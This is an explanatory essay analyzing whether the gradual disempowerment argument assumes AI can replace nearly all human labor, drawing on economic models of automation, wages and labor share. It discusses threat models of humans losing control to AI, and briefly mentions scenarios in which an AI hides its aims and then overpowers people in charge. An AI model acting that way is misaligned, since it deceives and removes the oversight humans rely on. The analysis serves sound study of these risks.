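# Does the gradual disempowerment argument assume that AI can replace nearly all human labor?

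## The argument that institutions serve people because they need them

Gradual disempowerment is a hypothesis about how people could lose control of their societies to artificial intelligence (AI) without any person or AI seizing it. Companies, governments and individuals would hand one role after another to AI, each time because it does the job better or for less money. No single step would look like a loss of control, but after enough of them people would have little say in what happens and no way to get it back.

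The main statement of the idea is *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud put online in January 2025. A version retitled *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* appeared that July in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. (An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other permanent loss of humanity's prospects.) A position paper argues for a view and need not report experiments, so the strength of this one depends on its reasoning. CBS News presented the idea to a general audience in October 2026 in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

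The gradual disempowerment argument rests on the dependence claim, which holds that institutions serve people largely because they need people's labor, thinking and cooperation. If that is right, a technology that removes the need also removes much of the reason institutions serve people. Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, summarized the idea in a January 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed."

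### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues' first claim is that the large systems people live in, such as governments and economies, are "fairly aligned", meaning that they mostly reward and produce outcomes people want. People influence these systems, which in turn shape their future. Wars and pollution are exceptions. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a summary of the problem for people choosing careers, defends this claim by noting that humanity has, on net, grown more numerous, richer and longer-lived. Nothing guarantees that this will continue, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that the alignment is neither automatic nor inherent.

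The second claim is about what keeps the systems aligned. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two mechanisms. Explicit alignment is deliberate steering, such as voting and consumer choice. Implicit alignment arises because institutions need human participation, whether or not anyone is trying to steer them.

The coffee trade shows how explicit and implicit alignment differ. Alignment is explicit when people buy the coffee they like and switch brands when they don't, because producers have to respond to keep their customers. But the trade also needs pickers, roasters, drivers and baristas. An employer who wants them must offer wages they will accept, has some interest in their being healthy and trained enough to work, and loses money when they quit. This alignment is implicit because it follows from the employer's need for workers, without anyone having to vote for it. The two mechanisms also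 reinforce each other, since most people buy coffee with money they earn from wages.

Kulveit and colleagues think implicit alignment is easy to overlook because no one has ever seen a society without it. This also makes their own argument hard to test directly. No modern economy has stopped needing its people, so the evidence has to come from partial cases like rentier states, which fund themselves mainly from sources such as oil revenue and need little tax from their citizens.

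The third claim is about AI. If the systems come to rely less on human labor and thinking, people lose some of their ability to align them, and outcomes may drift away from what people want. Both mechanisms weaken, including the explicit one. A coffee drinker without a wage has less influence on the coffee market, and a voter has less leverage over a government that can do without their work and taxes. The claim links less reliance to less alignment, but as stated it doesn't specify how much human labor and thinking must be replaced.

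Fourth, existing systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. Duvenaud's example is clickbait. Viewers regret the time they spend on it, and its makers know what they are making, but a maker who switches to long educational videos loses views. Giving every video maker an obedient AI would leave those incentives in place and make people better at following them. Of the six claims, this one depends least on replacing people, since a human producer with a very good tool would do the same damage.

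The fifth claim is that the systems are interdependent, so trouble in one spreads to the others. People who were losing economic power would naturally try to use the state to protect it, through laws or taxes. But companies that profit from replacing workers have a motive to oppose these measures, and their growing profits allow them to lobby and to pay to shape public opinion. If either works, they become richer still. Kulveit and colleagues use this loop to explain why people might notice what was happening and still fail to stop it.

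Finally, if the systems drift far enough and do so together, people end up disempowered, which Kulveit and colleagues define as being unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. In the extreme case, people could not even feed and protect themselves. They reason that human flourishing takes a great deal of land, energy and materials, which a civilization no longer steered by people might put to other uses.

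That last claim covers two different outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but lose their share of influence. The European aristocracy after the Industrial Revolution is a rough precedent. As a class it lost power to manufacturers and voters, but many of its members still lived comfortably. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even basic needs or freedoms. Showing that relative disempowerment will happen does not show that absolute disempowerment will, and some people would not regard the relative kind as a catastrophe. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that some versions of disempowerment could look like a utopia, with benevolent AI systems running a society of happy people.

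### What the economy, the state and culture need people for

The economy depends on people as workers and responds to their spending as customers. Kulveit and colleagues put the US labor share, the part of national income paid for human work, at about 60% of gross domestic product (GDP), and consumer spending at around 70%. The two numbers overlap because the first measures how income reaches people and the second measures how buyers use it. Both are sound as round figures. In FRED, the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, *Share of Labour Compensation in GDP at Current National Prices* starts at 62.8% in 1950 and runs to 2023, and *Shares of gross domestic product* has consumer spending at 67.8% in the first quarter of 2024. Firms pay people to work, and people spend much of that pay on what firms make. If AI did the work, the income would go first to whoever owned the AI,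 and production would tend to follow the owners' spending.

States need people to pay taxes, staff offices, fight wars and keep the economy growing. Duvenaud argues that Western states have treated their citizens well for the past two or three centuries because they needed them, and in particular because freedom, private property and self-determination turned out to be the best way to achieve growth. Being needed is not enough to secure decent treatment. North Korea, which Duvenaud mentions to show how little control people can have over a government, also depends on its people's work, and it treats them terribly. A more defensible claim is that states that treated people well grew richer and stronger than states that did not, and that AI could remove this advantage. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government that drew most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits would have little incentive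 to keep its citizens represented.

Duvenaud adds that people who live on a universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone) can improve their position mainly through politics, by campaigning for a larger payment. Many would become something like full-time activists. Governments, having already lost their main reason to welcome public participation, would then have a reason to limit it.

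Culture here means norms, beliefs, stories and art, all of which people have so far had to create and pass on themselves. A group whose norms made its members unable to work, defend themselves or raise children tended to shrink or adopt a neighbor's ways. Duvenaud's extreme example is the Cathars, a Christian sect that he describes as believing in no violence and no sex, and that no longer exists. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a partly critical response to the paper, restates the point that cultural evolution has had to stay within the range of cultures that keep people economically productive, and therefore alive, and that this constraint would lapse once AI made human labor obsolete.

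Duvenaud thinks that wealth and a single global culture have already weakened the old filter. AI adds a second producer of culture, since AI systems could develop norms and ideas largely among themselves. It also adds a new channel for spreading culture, because people already spend a good part of their day talking to machines.

### No sudden takeover

Kulveit and colleagues describe a catastrophe that requires neither a jump in AI capability nor a coordinated attempt by AI systems to gain power. In most accounts of AI catastrophe, by contrast, an AI system acquires its own aims, perhaps hides them for a while, then gains a decisive lead in ability and uses it to overpower the people in charge.

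In this argument, competition pushes institutions to replace people with AI. In a scenario from 80,000 Hours, a financial firm adopts an AI trading system that beats human traders, and politicians use AI advisers to win elections. These first adopters gain an advantage, so their rivals copy them. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI, and the share price falls because the AI had the better strategy. Officials no longer understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them. Duvenaud gives the example of surgery. Once machines operate more safely than people, a hospital that uses a human surgeon puts the patient's life at risk, so it would make no difference if everyone were fond of human surgeons.

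Duvenaud assumes throughout that engineers have solved the problem of making AI do what its operators want. Critics find it hard to accept that people would still lose power in that case. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* grants that people could lose power without any AI explicitly seeking it, but argues that these paths still rely on AI being misaligned and are much less worrying than AI that does seek power. The objection is that if everyone has a loyal and very capable AI adviser, the advisers should see the danger coming and help people avoid it. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope and gives two replies. One is that foresight does not guarantee coordination, as with a world war that everybody can see approaching. The other is that governments may not allow citizens to own an AI that would organize an effective protest against them. The first reply shows that good advice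 can fail, but not that it would fail here. The second is stronger, though it reintroduces someone deliberately holding on to power.

Disempowerment may also be partly gradual and partly sudden. Duvenaud thinks the most likely course is slow erosion, during which armies automate and citizens lose touch with state institutions, followed by a coup or another quick seizure of power. The paper's purpose was to show that the slow erosion alone could be enough to disempower people.

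### A gradual path to a demanding endpoint

An argument that competition pushes everyone the same way, whatever they would prefer, can be criticized as technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and largely determines how society changes. On this view, laws, habits and political choices can delay the outcome or alter its details, but not decide it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, finds that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

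The argument may require extreme progress in AI even if that progress comes gradually, in small steps. Kulveit and colleagues expect machines to become more competitive than people in "almost all societal functions", including companionship. Read literally, that comes close to the capability premise, the assumption that AI will be able to do nearly all the work people do at a competitive cost. The third claim, however, is only that systems will become *less* reliant on people.

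A formal model helps to show what hangs on the difference. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, treats humans and AI as two parties dividing a stock of resources. A number θ stands for the AI's independence: at 0 it produces nothing without people, and at 1 it produces just as much without them. Suppose the AI cares nothing for people and they have no way to hurt it. A deal can then leave both sides better off than they would be without each other only while

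θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h),

where x̄ is the share of resources that keeps human labor and institutions running, and x_h is the share people must receive to live as well as they did before AI. The AI accepts a deal only if what it gives up costs it less than doing without people would.

If AI makes resources in human hands ten times as productive, people need only a tenth of the total to match their old standard of living. If x̄ is no larger than that, trade can protect them until θ reaches 0.9, shortly before the AI is fully independent. In Mohseni's account, two developments would end the AI's dependence on people altogether: AI that can do all the work people do, and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing. Mohseni assumes, rather than derives, that independence rises with capability. If new tasks for people keep appearing, the dependence need not end.

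The model doesn't perfectly fit the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, in which AI systems may simply be following instructions. (Mohseni answers that the second party is then whoever controls the AI.) The model also measures output, which may bear little relation to the number of tasks AI can perform. An AI that could do 99 out of 100 tasks would still depend on people if nothing worked without the last one. It is therefore unclear whether AI must be able to replace people at nearly every task before they lose their influence over institutions.

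## Where the argument assumes that AI can replace nearly everyone

None of Kulveit and colleagues' six claims is about how much human work AI will be able to do. The argument may still assume near-total substitutability, meaning that AI could replace a person in almost any task without loss of output. One way to check is to write out every step from better AI to a permanent loss of human influence, including steps the six claims leave out.

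### The premises

Each premise in this reconstruction is about what AI is able to do, whether people adopt it, or how institutions behave.

1. Ability: AI will become able to do nearly all the work people do, at a competitive cost. This is the capability premise.
2. Adoption: Competition will push companies, governments and individuals to use AI wherever it does a job better or for less money, and those who hold out will lose ground.
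3. Adoption: As AI takes over existing roles, people will not find enough other work that institutions need from them.
4. Institutions: Institutions serve people largely because they need people's labor, thinking and cooperation. This is the dependence claim.
5. Institutions: Voting, law, ownership and consumer choice will not make up for the lost need.
6. Institutions: People will be unable to regain their influence, and institutions will eventually put the land, energy and materials that people live on to other uses.

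Together these lead to absolute disempowerment. Someone who accepts all but the part about land, energy and materials should still expect relative disempowerment. The list omits Kulveit and colleagues' claim about existing bad incentives, which does not depend on AI replacing anyone.

Almost everything in the original six claims is about institutions, but those claims depend on premises about ability and adoption, since institutions that still need people have no new reason to neglect them. In *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, a sympathetic blogger, jesswhittles, identifies one assumption of each kind: AI will do most cognitive tasks better than people, companies will automate most valuable work, and people will not keep high-level control over the AI systems in the economy. jesswhittles calls these assumptions debatable but not unreasonable.

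A reader of that post disputed the assumption about ability, pointing out that nobody could read 10,000 years ago or program 500 years ago. The reader argued that new tools bring out abilities people did not know they had, so by the time AI can do everything people do today, people using AI will be doing things no one can yet imagine.

How much this objection matters depends on what "nearly all the work people do" covers. If it covers only the work people do now, the objection is serious, because new kinds of work could keep institutions dependent on people indefinitely. The argument therefore has to assume that AI can do nearly all the work a person could learn to do, including new kinds. This is much harder to establish, because an AI could match people at every job that exists in 2026 and still be unable to do the jobs that appear later.

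### How Kulveit and colleagues word the assumption

Several passages in *Gradual Disempowerment* seem to assume very little about AI. The version that Kulveit and colleagues put online in January 2025 was subtitled *Systemic Existential Risks from Incremental AI Development*, and according to its abstract, "even incremental improvements" in AI can undermine human influence. They add in the conclusion that the danger does not depend on any "single transformative advance". When they discuss the state, they consider AI doing "a large portion of overall labor", which could be much less than nearly all of it.

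Other passages assume that AI can replace people in nearly all roles. The discussion of the economy is about AI that can compete at "virtually any cognitive task" and includes a future in which labor's share of income approaches zero. The discussion of culture extends to AI "in all roles". The summary attributes people's loss of influence to machines that are more competitive than people in "almost all societal functions".

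The capability premise is stated openly, and the summary even presents competitive machine alternatives as the central cause of disempowerment. But the premise is missing from the list of claims that are supposed to support the argument.

The word "incremental" makes this assumption easier to miss. "Even incremental improvements can undermine human influence" could mean that AI slightly more capable than today's would be enough to disempower people, or that much more capable AI would be enough, even if it arrived in small steps. On the first reading, the argument wouldn't need to assume that AI can replace nearly everyone. The summary supports the second reading, because the sentence about an "incremental increase" in capabilities comes directly before the one about almost all societal functions.

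The modest and strong passages can also be read as compatible. The modest ones would describe a single small improvement, which may weaken people's influence a little, and the strong ones would describe the sum of very many improvements, which disempowerment requires. This is probably the fairest interpretation, but the conclusion still depends on the strong passages being right.

Kulveit and colleagues dropped "Incremental AI Development" from the title of the version published at ICML that July, but its abstract still opens with "incremental advancements", and its lay summary still mentions both an "incremental increase" and "almost all societal functions". The premise is as strong as before, and it is still not one of the numbered claims.

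For their strongest passage on AI's abilities, Kulveit and colleagues cite *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, by the economists Korinek and Stiglitz (2017). Korinek and Stiglitz treat AI as a form of "worker-replacing technological progress" and analyze who would gain and lose from it, and how policy could help the losers. Their analysis is good support for the idea that AI might reduce the need for workers instead of moving them to other jobs, but weaker support for the idea that AI will be able to do almost everything, because it is mainly about the consequences of replacement. Nottingham points out in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* that the one chart in Kulveit and colleagues' paper also starts from a scenario in which machines eventually automate every task.

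People who restate the argument tend to put the premise first. Rob Wiblin's summary of his 80,000 Hours interview with Duvenaud opens with "AI that can do all the work a human can do". In the interview itself, Wiblin supposes that AI has reached or passed the human level, and Duvenaud continues from there. Zvi Mowshowitz's sympathetic commentary, *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, begins with AI matching people in general ability and then becoming superintelligent, and keeps "gradual" in quotation marks.

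*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* criticizes the argument but accepts that AI will make human labor obsolete, and disputes the predictions about what happens afterwards. When both sides take near-total replacement for granted, they have little reason to examine it. *Why do we need social singularity?* is an exception. It criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress "explicitly or implicitly". "Implicitly" is accurate for the six claims, but not for the gradual disempowerment paper as a whole.

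Some parts of the argument assume less replacement of human labor than others. Duvenaud told Wiblin that if 30% or 40% of people had large amounts of free time and energy, a state that allowed them to protest as freely as people can today would collapse. The other 60% or 70% could still be working. But this prediction is about unrest and repression, and a government facing unrest from a third of its people may still depend on the rest.

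### A gradual change can stop partway

"Gradual" describes how fast something changes, not how far it goes. Suppose AI took over 2% of the original human roles each year. The change in any single year would be small, but after 50 years people would have no roles left. If the process stopped after 20 years, people would still fill 60% of those roles. Both processes are gradual, but only the first meets the capability premise.

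One of the paper's coauthors had made this distinction years earlier. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger describe AI gradually replacing human workers until machines carry out most trade and consumption. They write that many people would find that future bleak, but that it is "not yet a global threat to human survival" and becomes one only "if taken far enough". In their extreme example, autonomous corporations have outcompeted and replaced all human institutions, and a fully mechanized economy sustains itself without people.

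This describes the endpoint more clearly than "almost all societal functions" does. A self-sustaining machine economy would have to mine, build, repair and generate power as well as think. "Virtually any cognitive task" leaves out the physical work, so an AI that could do every office job might still depend on electricians. The argument can cover physical work by adding robots, as Duvenaud does when writing for a general audience, but then it assumes progress in robotics as well as AI.

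Kulveit and colleagues never said the process would be fast, so slow progress doesn't count against their argument. But an unbroken run of small advances is not evidence that AI will eventually replace nearly everyone. Supporting that claim requires arguing that AI will eventually be able to do every large group of tasks, or at least every one that institutions depend on.

### Four things "AI replaces labor" can mean

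Disagreements about replacement are partly about the word. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, finds one group of speakers who expect AI to take over tasks while people keep their roles, often at a higher level, and another who expect a substitute labor force. Someone can say that AI "replaces labor" and mean any of the following:

- AI can do the task.
- AI can do it more cheaply than a person.
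- Employers use AI for it.
- Employers no longer need people for it.

AI may be able to do a task, but not more cheaply than a person. For example, if the tax rules change, an AI system might be able to update a hospital's payroll software, but it may need hundreds of attempts, and the computing could cost more than the time of the programmer who maintains the software.

Even if the price fell until the AI cost a tenth as much as the programmer, the hospital might not use it. Its rules may forbid outside systems from reading staff records, or its managers may not want to explain to 3,000 nurses why a machine got their pay wrong. Cheaper AI creates pressure to adopt it, and Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to overcome such resistance eventually, but a public hospital without close rivals might resist for a long time.

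Suppose the hospital gives in, and AI now writes all of its payroll code. The hospital may still need the programmer to find out what the payroll office wants, check the code and fix the system when it fails. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) similarly describes AI's output in software development as uneven and still heavily dependent on human judgment, verification and maintenance. A survey that counted lines of code would make it look as if AI had replaced the programmer almost completely, even if the hospital still needed one.

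The hospital stops needing a programmer only when AI also does the asking, checking and repairing. This is the meaning of "replace" that matters for gradual disempowerment, because the argument's claim about dependence is about whether institutions still need people. Test scores are evidence that AI can do tasks, and sales figures are evidence that employers use it, but neither directly shows that institutions have stopped depending on people.

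The programmer's case also reveals a weakness in the dependence claim. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* warns that companies are cutting the junior jobs where future experts learn their trade, which erodes skills the companies still rely on. If so, an institution can neglect people it needs, because the savings come before the damage. People could then lose some of the benefits of being needed long before AI can replace them. But an employer who runs short of experts may have to pay more for those who remain.

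Even if AI were better than people at everything, there might still be a need for human labor. Economists argue from comparative advantage that if the AI's time is limited, it makes sense to give it the work where its lead is greatest and leave people the work where its lead is smallest. Duvenaud accepts this in the 80,000 Hours interview, and agrees that there is always valuable work left to do. So in principle, someone could always employ people at some wage.

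He replies that hiring people has costs besides their wages, because someone has to recruit them, supervise them and correct their mistakes. He notes that employers would not want to hire 12-year-olds for even a dollar an hour, even if it were legal. Wiblin takes this further and imagines businesses that have rebuilt their factories and offices around AI, where a person would slow everything down and introduce errors. Human help would then have negative value, so it would not be worth hiring people at any wage.

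This reply is plausible for work that depends on speed and precision, but it requires more of AI than the capability premise, under which AI only has to match people at a competitive cost. AI would have to be so much better than people, or the workplace so thoroughly adapted to AI, that including people would be more trouble than it was worth. Wiblin concedes that machines might have to be well above the human level before people could not get jobs at all, but thinks this only delays the outcome.

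Institutions in general would stop needing people only if AI replaced workers in nearly every occupation, including ones that do not exist yet. If a hospital replaces its programmer with AI, another employer may still need that person for something else.

### If, eventually, or by a certain date

The capability premise can be a conditional, meaning that the rest of the argument applies if AI becomes able to do nearly all human work, with no claim that it will. It can also be a prediction that AI will eventually become able to do so, or a forecast of the year or decade when it will.

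Kulveit and colleagues make some claims conditionally and others as predictions without a date. Their claim about institutions relying less on people is conditional, but they are more confident in their lay summary, where they describe what happens "once" machines displace human participation and warn of "eventual" disempowerment. They quote a dated forecast by Critch, but only in their survey of related work, and none of their premises depends on it.

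In *Will AI make us obsolete?*, an article for *The Guardian Weekly*, Duvenaud (2025) makes the same move. He writes that people will become obsolete by default "if AI and robotics keep improving", and shortly afterwards that developers are "on track to build better replacements for humans in almost every role". A skeptic could accept the first statement and reject the second.

The conditional alone can't support the conclusion that humanity faces an existential risk. It is a claim about a possible world, and it would be just as true if AI had no chance of ever reaching the required level. The size of the risk depends on two probabilities:

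risk = p × q

Here p is the probability that AI will ever be able to do nearly all human work, and q is the probability that people would then be permanently disempowered. If p were 50% and q were 20%, to take invented numbers, the risk by this route would be 10%. Most of *Gradual Disempowerment* is an argument that q is high. Its conclusion also requires that p not be tiny, and this is where the undated prediction comes in, at least in the weak form that AI might well get there. Certainty is unnecessary, because Kulveit and colleagues conclude that there is a substantial risk, not that disaster is inevitable. (Wiblin's summary does use the word "inevitably", and so attributes to the paper a stronger claim than it makes.)

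No date is necessary either. A permanent loss of human influence would be an existential catastrophe in 2040 or in 2240.

Justifying urgent action, by contrast, requires some view about timing. Suppose it would take 20 years to build tax systems and political institutions that could protect people who are no longer needed. A one-in-five chance of losing the ability to build them within those 20 years would be a strong reason to start now. If the loss were certain but 200 years away, there would be time to study the problem first. Someone arguing for urgent action therefore has to show that the ability could be lost before the remedies are in place, but doesn't have to predict the year in which AI will be able to do everything.

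If companies that profit from automation gain political power as it spreads, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, people could lose the ability to change course well before AI can do nearly all human work, while many of them still have jobs. This makes the case for early action stronger than the assumption about AI's capabilities alone would suggest. But the case also requires an estimate of when people would lose that ability, which depends on politics as much as on technology.

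The lay summary makes one claim about the near future, that decision-makers will "soon" face pressure to reduce human involvement. This modest forecast about adoption could come true in every industry even if AI never became able to do the last tenth of the work. Duvenaud's forecast is bolder. Wiblin reports that he puts the probability of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80%. That estimate applies to the outcome as a whole, so one cannot infer from it when Duvenaud expects AI to be able to do nearly everything, or whether he thinks that must happen before doom.

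If people would be disempowered once AI replaced nearly all human labor, even a small chance of that happening justifies some cheap measures. jesswhittles highlights one that Kulveit and colleagues suggest, tracking how much of GDP comes from AI. A statistical office could start doing this without deciding whether full replacement is 10 years away or impossible. Banning AI from whole categories of work, which the same post considers, would cost much more and would need a correspondingly stronger forecast that full replacement will happen.

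## How much automation it takes for human work to lose its value

In a competitive economy, employers pay people roughly what their work adds to output, so wages give some idea of how much the economy needs people. But wages can rise while labor's share of income falls. If wages tripled while output grew a hundredfold, a labor share of 60% would fall to less than 2%. Workers would still be much richer, so their disempowerment would be relative rather than absolute.

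### Tasks in order of complexity

The economic model behind the chart in *Gradual Disempowerment* comes from *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can do. Korinek and Suh divide work into tasks much smaller than those in a job description. Teaching economics, for example, involves recalling theories, preparing slides and noticing from students' faces how well they are following.

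Korinek and Suh then order all tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by how much computing a machine needs. People would rank the tasks differently, since adding up a spreadsheet takes a machine almost no computing and walking over uneven ground takes a lot. At any moment, machines can do every task up to some level of complexity, called the frontier of automation, and only people can do the rest. The frontier advances steadily as computing improves. The effect on wages depends largely on whether there is a most complex task for the frontier to reach.

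In the bounded case, there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, because a human brain can only do so much computing. Automation eventually reaches that limit, and from then on machines can do every task. Wages then collapse to the cost of using a machine for the same work, however much people save and invest.

Wages begin to collapse before machines can do every task. When machines can do all but a few tasks, there are more than enough workers for those few. The surplus workers go back to tasks that machines can also do, where employers will pay them no more than a machine costs. Because these workers would take a better-paid job doing the human-only tasks, wages there fall to the same level.

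In the unbounded case, there is always a harder task, so machines might be able to do 99% of tasks, and later 99.9%, without ever reaching 100%. Wages then depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. Automation crowds workers into fewer tasks, which eventually pushes wages down, while investment in more machines makes human work scarcer relative to machines, which pushes wages up.

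Suppose machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. With the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, labor's share of income goes to zero if that fraction is above 18%. If it is below 18%, wages grow forever, even as the share of tasks that machines can do approaches 100%.

Taken literally, the unbounded case is hard to reconcile with a finite brain. It makes more sense if it means that the line of tasks is so long that machines will not reach the end for centuries, or that society refuses to automate some of them. The bounded case must assume that machines will reach the end soon enough to matter.

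### The scenario in the chart

Kulveit and colleagues say their chart was inspired by Korinek and Suh. It follows a bounded scenario, in which the fraction of tasks that only people can do "collapses to zero". In Korinek and Suh's original simulation, this takes 20 years. Workers start with 66% of income, and their wages rise a little before collapsing. Output ends up growing by 18% a year, and almost all of the gains go to the owners of machines.

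Korinek and Suh also simulated three scenarios that the chart leaves out:

- Business as usual: tasks never run out, and machines take over 1% of the remaining ones each year. Output grows by about 2% a year and wages roughly keep up.
- Faster full automation: machines can do everything within 5 years, and wages collapse after about 3.
- A burst of automation: AI quickly takes over a large share of tasks, but a long tail remains, perhaps for legal or cultural reasons. Wages collapse at first. Around year 9, after enough investment in machines, human work becomes scarce again and wages start to grow.

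The burst scenario is especially relevant to gradual disempowerment. For the first few years it would look much like the chart, but the collapse in wages would be temporary. People's influence might not recover along with their wages, because companies and governments might have changed the rules in the meantime.

The chart is a reasonable illustration of the argument, but it assumes full automation from the start, so it doesn't support the prediction. That support has to come from the reason Kulveit and colleagues give for expecting AI to differ from earlier machines. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people other tasks to move to, but AI could compete for those tasks as well.

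### What the last tasks are worth

A simplified version of Korinek and Suh's formula shows how much the last few tasks can matter:

Y = [β^(1−ρ) K^ρ + (1−β)^(1−ρ) L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, β is the share of tasks that machines can do, K is the number of machines, and L is the amount of human labor, fixed at 1. The exponent ρ equals (σ−1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can make up for another. When σ is below 1, the scarce tasks limit output. A machine does as much as a worker at any task it can do, and a worker without machines would produce an output of 1.

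The formula applies when there are at least β/(1−β) machines per worker, which is 9 if machines can do 90% of tasks. With fewer machines, there are surplus workers, and people earn the same as machines whatever the value of σ.

| σ | Tasks machines can do | Machines (K) | Output | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | 9 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 100 | 55 | 31 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 1,000 | 93 | 86 | 93% |
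| 0.5 | 99% | 1,000 | 926 | 86 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 1,000 | 1,001 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 90% | 1,000 | 919 | 10 | 1% |

When σ is 0.5 and machines can do 90% of tasks, adding machines makes people more valuable. Going from 9 machines to 1,000 raises the labor share from 10% to 93%. The extra machines can only help with tasks that machines already do well, so output increasingly depends on the 10% that people do. These human tasks are bottleneck tasks, which would keep output from exceeding 100 even with infinitely many machines.

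If machines then learn to do 99% of tasks, output rises tenfold and the labor share falls from 93% to 9%. The wage is 86 both before and after, but in between it peaks at about 266, when machines can do 97% of tasks. By 99.9% it falls to about 1, the same as under full automation. Someone watching only wages would therefore see them rise for a long time, then suddenly collapse during the last 3% of tasks. The labor share falls earlier and is already down to about half when wages peak.

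When σ is 2, the last tasks to be automated hardly matter. With 1,000 machines able to do 90% of tasks, the labor share is already about 1%. If everyone stopped working, output would fall only from 919 to 900, because more of what machines do can make up for the missing human tasks. With σ at 0.5, output would fall from 93 to zero.

The worker in the last row of the table still earns about ten times what a worker without machines would produce. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a related model, where more AI raises wages but reduces labor's share of income if the elasticity of substitution between AI and labor is between 1 and about 3. Above about 3, more AI reduces both.

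Past data suggest that σ is below 1. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use 0.3 for the elasticity between tasks, citing studies that put the elasticity between capital and labor at roughly 0.3 to 0.7. The figure for tasks should be lower because firms can also replace labor with capital by automating more tasks. They also note that the number of transistors on a chip has grown 50-million-fold since the 1970s, but the share of US business income that pays for computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen.

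Alex Imas notes in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that a cook who follows most of the steps of a recipe has not made most of a meal. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls the missing steps weak links. For example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert.

Weak links could delay the effects of AI for a long time. Jones and Tonetti simulated a future in which automation continues at its historical pace, and economic growth reached only 2.5% a year by 2075. When they assumed that the whole economy would automate as fast as the computer industry had, growth exploded around 2060, after machines had taken over the last weak links. Both simulations base the speed of automation on data that end in 2023 or earlier, so they are better evidence of how much the last tasks matter than of when AI will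 learn to do them.

If σ is below 1, AI that could do 90% of tasks would not make human work worthless, provided there were enough machines. It could even raise the wages of people whose work AI could not do. In Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, for example, wages in cognitive jobs grow more slowly than they would without AI, while wages in other jobs grow faster. The economic part of the gradual disempowerment argument therefore seems to require AI that can do very nearly all tasks.

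Average wages can hide differences between workers, however. In a version of Korinek and Suh's model where workers differ in skill, a shrinking group at the top may earn ever more while everyone else's wages fall to the cost of having machines do the same work. The economy would then need human work only from that group.

### Would wages collapse after full automation?

The wage of 1 after full automation depends on two simplifying assumptions, that a machine equals one worker and that productivity otherwise stays the same. Trammell (2025) argues in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* that economic theory alone cannot determine whether full automation would raise or lower wages. In almost every model, output rises greatly and the labor share falls greatly. Wages are the product of the two, so they could rise or fall.

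Trammell compares the arrival of robots that can do any job to an increase in population. If twice as many people had twice as many tools, wages would stay about the same. If robots are expensive to build compared with tools that help people work, most of the new wealth goes into tools and wages rise, but if robots are cheap, wages fall.

Trammell also calls Korinek and Suh's calculation of the final wage "misguided". They hold one number in the formula fixed while making machines and people perfect substitutes, but holding a different number fixed would be equally legitimate and could give a completely different wage. Trammell reports that Korinek agreed there was no particular justification for the choice. This objection undermines the prediction that wages would end up low, but not the prediction about labor's share of income.

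Two other reasons to expect low wages are better. Land, energy and minerals are limited, and if robots compete with people for them, each additional robot leaves less for everyone else to work with. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* uses this kind of diminishing return to argue that wages could plausibly fall below what people need to survive. Trammell describes how wages could also fall if investment moves from tools that people use to machines that work alone.

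Scarce resources can lower wages even if AI never automates every task. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource that accounts for 10% of income to their business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about 10 years. After 25 years, workers earn no more than machines, even though some tasks still require people. But they find that wages could rise again if AI also automated research and made everything more productive, at least until scarce resources held back growth.

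In nearly every model, full automation leads to relative disempowerment through the economy, but absolute disempowerment depends largely on Kulveit and colleagues' further claim about land, energy and materials.

### Work that growth does not depend on

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo derives a low labor share without assuming that AI would take over every job. He assumes that AI developers eventually learn how to automate every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing, but some of that work might still use too much computing to be worth automating.

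Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, or else become infinitely valuable. Possible examples are producing energy, growing food and advancing science. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, which might include hospitality, crafts, literature and the work of academic economists.

As computing becomes abundant, AI comes to do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still work alongside it. If people alone did some of this work, their output would stay fixed while the output of everything else grew, and they would hold back the whole economy. It would eventually be worth using AI for their tasks too, so comparative advantage doesn't reserve any bottleneck work for people. Some supplementary work may remain exclusively human because the computing would be more useful elsewhere.

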